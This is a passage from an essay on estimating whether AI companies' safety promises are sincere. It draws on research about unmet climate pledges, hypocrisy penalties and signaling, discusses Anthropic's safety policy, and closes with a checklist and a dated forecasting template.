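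A company with no government customers gives up nothing by refusing military work, so its refusal is weak evidence of sincerity. A year without an accident may also be mostly luck. If a careful company has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 20% chance, the careful company is only about 1.1 times as likely (90% versus 80%) to have a year without one.

**Famous promises.** The news can miss the outcomes of many corporate promises, as climate targets show. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, studied 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. They found that 633 met their targets and 88 failed, but they could find no outcome for the other 320. The success rate was 88% among companies with a known outcome, but it could be anywhere from 61% to 92% among all the companies, depending on what happened to the 320.

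The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no company press release about missing a target. Announcing a target brought wide coverage and pleased the agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct. The researchers found no significant penalty in share prices or environmental scores for missing one. A company could therefore get most of the good publicity on the day it made the pledge. Pledging has also become so common that it distinguishes few large companies. By 2025, 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target, according to *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026).

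People who know that some outcomes are missing don't always correct for them. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), participants saw only a selected part of the evidence. Some corrected fully for the missing part, but many formed their beliefs as if it didn't exist.

Fairfield and Charman recommend recording testimony as "this source said this" rather than as fact. Oliver Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that its safety policy bound the company. His recollection is useful, but he has a stake as a critic, and the conversations were private. Mowshowitz also quotes written comments in which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Those comments are better evidence, because anyone can read them and Hubinger had no reason to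 help Anthropic's critics. Employees who now say the policy was always flexible also have a stake, since many of them own Anthropic shares.

A company that promises nothing can't be a hypocrite, and people punish hypocrites heavily. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* found that people think worse of someone who condemns a bad act while secretly doing it than of someone who falsely denies doing it. In *Hypocrisy penalty*, Connelly and Trudell similarly found that after news of misconduct, share prices fell 1.5% overnight at companies whose letters to shareholders had talked a lot about virtue, and 0.4% at the others. An observer who reacts the same way may prefer a company that promises no precautions and takes none to one that promises ten and takes seven.

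These penalties seem to conflict with the finding that companies were not penalized for missing climate targets. Publicity probably explains much of the difference, because Connelly and Trudell measured reactions to misconduct that made the news, and almost none of the missed targets did. Connelly and Trudell also found no extra penalty for hypocrisy when investors expected a company to perform well, so shareholders may do little to punish a fast-growing AI company for it. Customers may be less forgiving. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019), which combined two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 companies, found that consumers buy less from companies that falsely claim to be responsible.

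A company can reduce the penalty for hypocrisy by admitting its failings early. *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* (Association for Psychological Science) found that people who condemned an act but admitted sometimes doing it were judged no more harshly than people who did it and said nothing. Such an admission is useful information, but an opportunistic company might also make one to protect itself against later charges of hypocrisy.

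Once companies know what outsiders count as a sacrifice, they can stage one. If observers give credit for delaying a release, Northmere could announce a March date that it never expected to meet, then "delay for safety" until May, when it had always planned to launch. Notices to suppliers and business partners might reveal the original plan. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* suggests asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show.

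Real sacrifices can mislead observers as well. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would naturally behave and in how easily they can improve their behavior for an audience. As the reward for good behavior rises, their conduct reveals more about the second trait and less about the first. For example, one company might test its models for six weeks when nobody is watching, and another for two. If customers begin to reward long tests, the second company may test for eight weeks because it has spare staff, while the first can manage only seven. The paper also shows that adding observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. A company's conduct before anyone was judging it is therefore especially valuable evidence.

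### "Sincerity doesn't matter if conduct is good"

Six weeks of outside testing makes a model equally safe whether its developer ordered the testing out of conviction or for publicity. Trying to judge motives may also reward companies that are good at talking about their values. *AI Safety Rhetoric* (Kim, 2026) therefore proposes treating a company's intentions as a black box. Kim would ask whether the company's public statements later became binding rules, and whether anyone could hold the company responsible if something went wrong.

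A company's motives matter less when the conduct being judged is already complete. Someone buying a tested model for a single job needs the test results but doesn't need to know why the developer ran the tests. Motives also matter less when a law or contract compels the company to continue.

Most people who rely on an AI company are relying on something it hasn't done yet. A hospital that signs a five-year contract needs the company to continue its safety testing even if customers stop asking for it or money runs short. Two suppliers with equally good tests today may differ greatly in how likely they are to continue, and an estimate of sincerity is meant to capture that likelihood. Philip Pettit's *Restating the claims* makes the general point that to enjoy someone's honesty, you need them to tell you the truth now and to be disposed to tell it if circumstances change.

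*Corporate Sincerity* (2025) argues that a company's claim to be exempt from a general duty because of its principles is justified only if the claim is sincere. The article says sincerity also matters when people are deciding whether a company deserves moral credit for doing the right thing. Most customers and legislators can leave the question of credit to others, but they do need to consider what the company will do next, because AI companies are still free to rewrite most of their safety promises.

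### "Nobody can know whether an organization is sincere"

One version of this objection is that a company has no mind, so it can't mean anything. Some philosophers reply that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to treat as the group's view, even if none of them believes it. In an article for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that this can't be right, because groups such as Enron lie. A group that lies says something it doesn't believe, but on this view its members could make the lie the group's belief just by agreeing to treat it as one.

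An observer doesn't need to settle that debate, because the estimate is about the people with the power to drop the position. Outsiders can study the decisions those people have made before. If three executives can rewrite a policy, their record matters more than the convictions of a thousand researchers who can't stop them.

In the other version, companies have motives but outsiders can't see them. We can't see people's motives either, but we still decide whom to trust by watching what they do when honesty is inconvenient. The Medicare lobbyists' statements before and after the 1964 election show that outsiders can often do the same with organizations. Broockman thinks researchers are also obliged to defend any claim about what a group wants against the possibility that the group is misrepresenting itself. Refusing to judge doesn't avoid the problem, because a legislator who accepts a company's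 pledge in place of a law has already assumed that the company will keep it.

Sometimes the evidence leaves the estimate near 50%. The observer should then ask for a contract or a law rather than rely on the company's word. The estimate also goes out of date when the people behind the position leave, so a new chief executive is a reason to estimate again.

### A checklist

1. What exactly did the company say, when, and to whom?
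2. Which specific motives, sincere and opportunistic, could explain it?
3. How often have companies kept similar promises?
4. What did the position cost, after subtracting what it earned?
5. Who was rewarding or punishing that position at the time?
6. What share of sincere companies would have done the same, and what share of opportunistic ones?
7. Which pieces of evidence come from the same decision or document?
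8. Who supplied each claim, and what do they gain if people believe it?
9. Which promises have no known outcome?
10. What did rivals that promised nothing do?
11. Did the company know that outsiders would give it credit for this?
12. Do the lowest and highest reasonable ratios lead to different decisions?
13. Who could drop the position tomorrow?

### Predictions for the next political change

An observer can explain almost any conduct after the fact, so it helps to write down what each explanation predicts. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, which makes December 2026 a good time to do so. An entry for Northmere might look like this:

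| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written | December 5, 2026 |
| Event | Democrats take control of Congress |
| Prediction | During 2027, Northmere endorses a bill that would let a regulator block its models, before the bill's first committee vote |
| What counts as a miss | It stays silent, waits until after the vote, or asks legislators to remove the blocking power |
| When to cancel the prediction | No such bill reaches a committee vote in 2027 |
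| Chance if sincere | 80% |
| Chance if opportunistic | 40% |
| Overall chance | 60% |
| Who decides the result | Someone with no shares in Northmere who didn't write the prediction |

The overall chance is halfway between 80% and 40% because the observer gives Northmere a 50% chance of being sincere. That estimate rises to 67% if Northmere endorses the bill and falls to 25% if it doesn't.

A prediction's score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The 60% prediction would score 0.16 if Northmere endorses the bill and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% will score 0.25. A single result proves little, but an observer who can't average below 0.25 over twenty predictions about several companies should stop trusting their own ratios.

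The definition of a miss deserves the most care. In April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Few commentators make such promises, but he didn't define "extended" or "important". That summer Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts. Habryka opened a betting market to test a related prediction, Hubinger's view that Anthropic's commitments might well force it to pause. By April the market probability was about 0%.

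Companies can read published predictions and act to satisfy them. An observer can guard against this by leaving a dated copy of some predictions with another person and publishing them only after the result is known.
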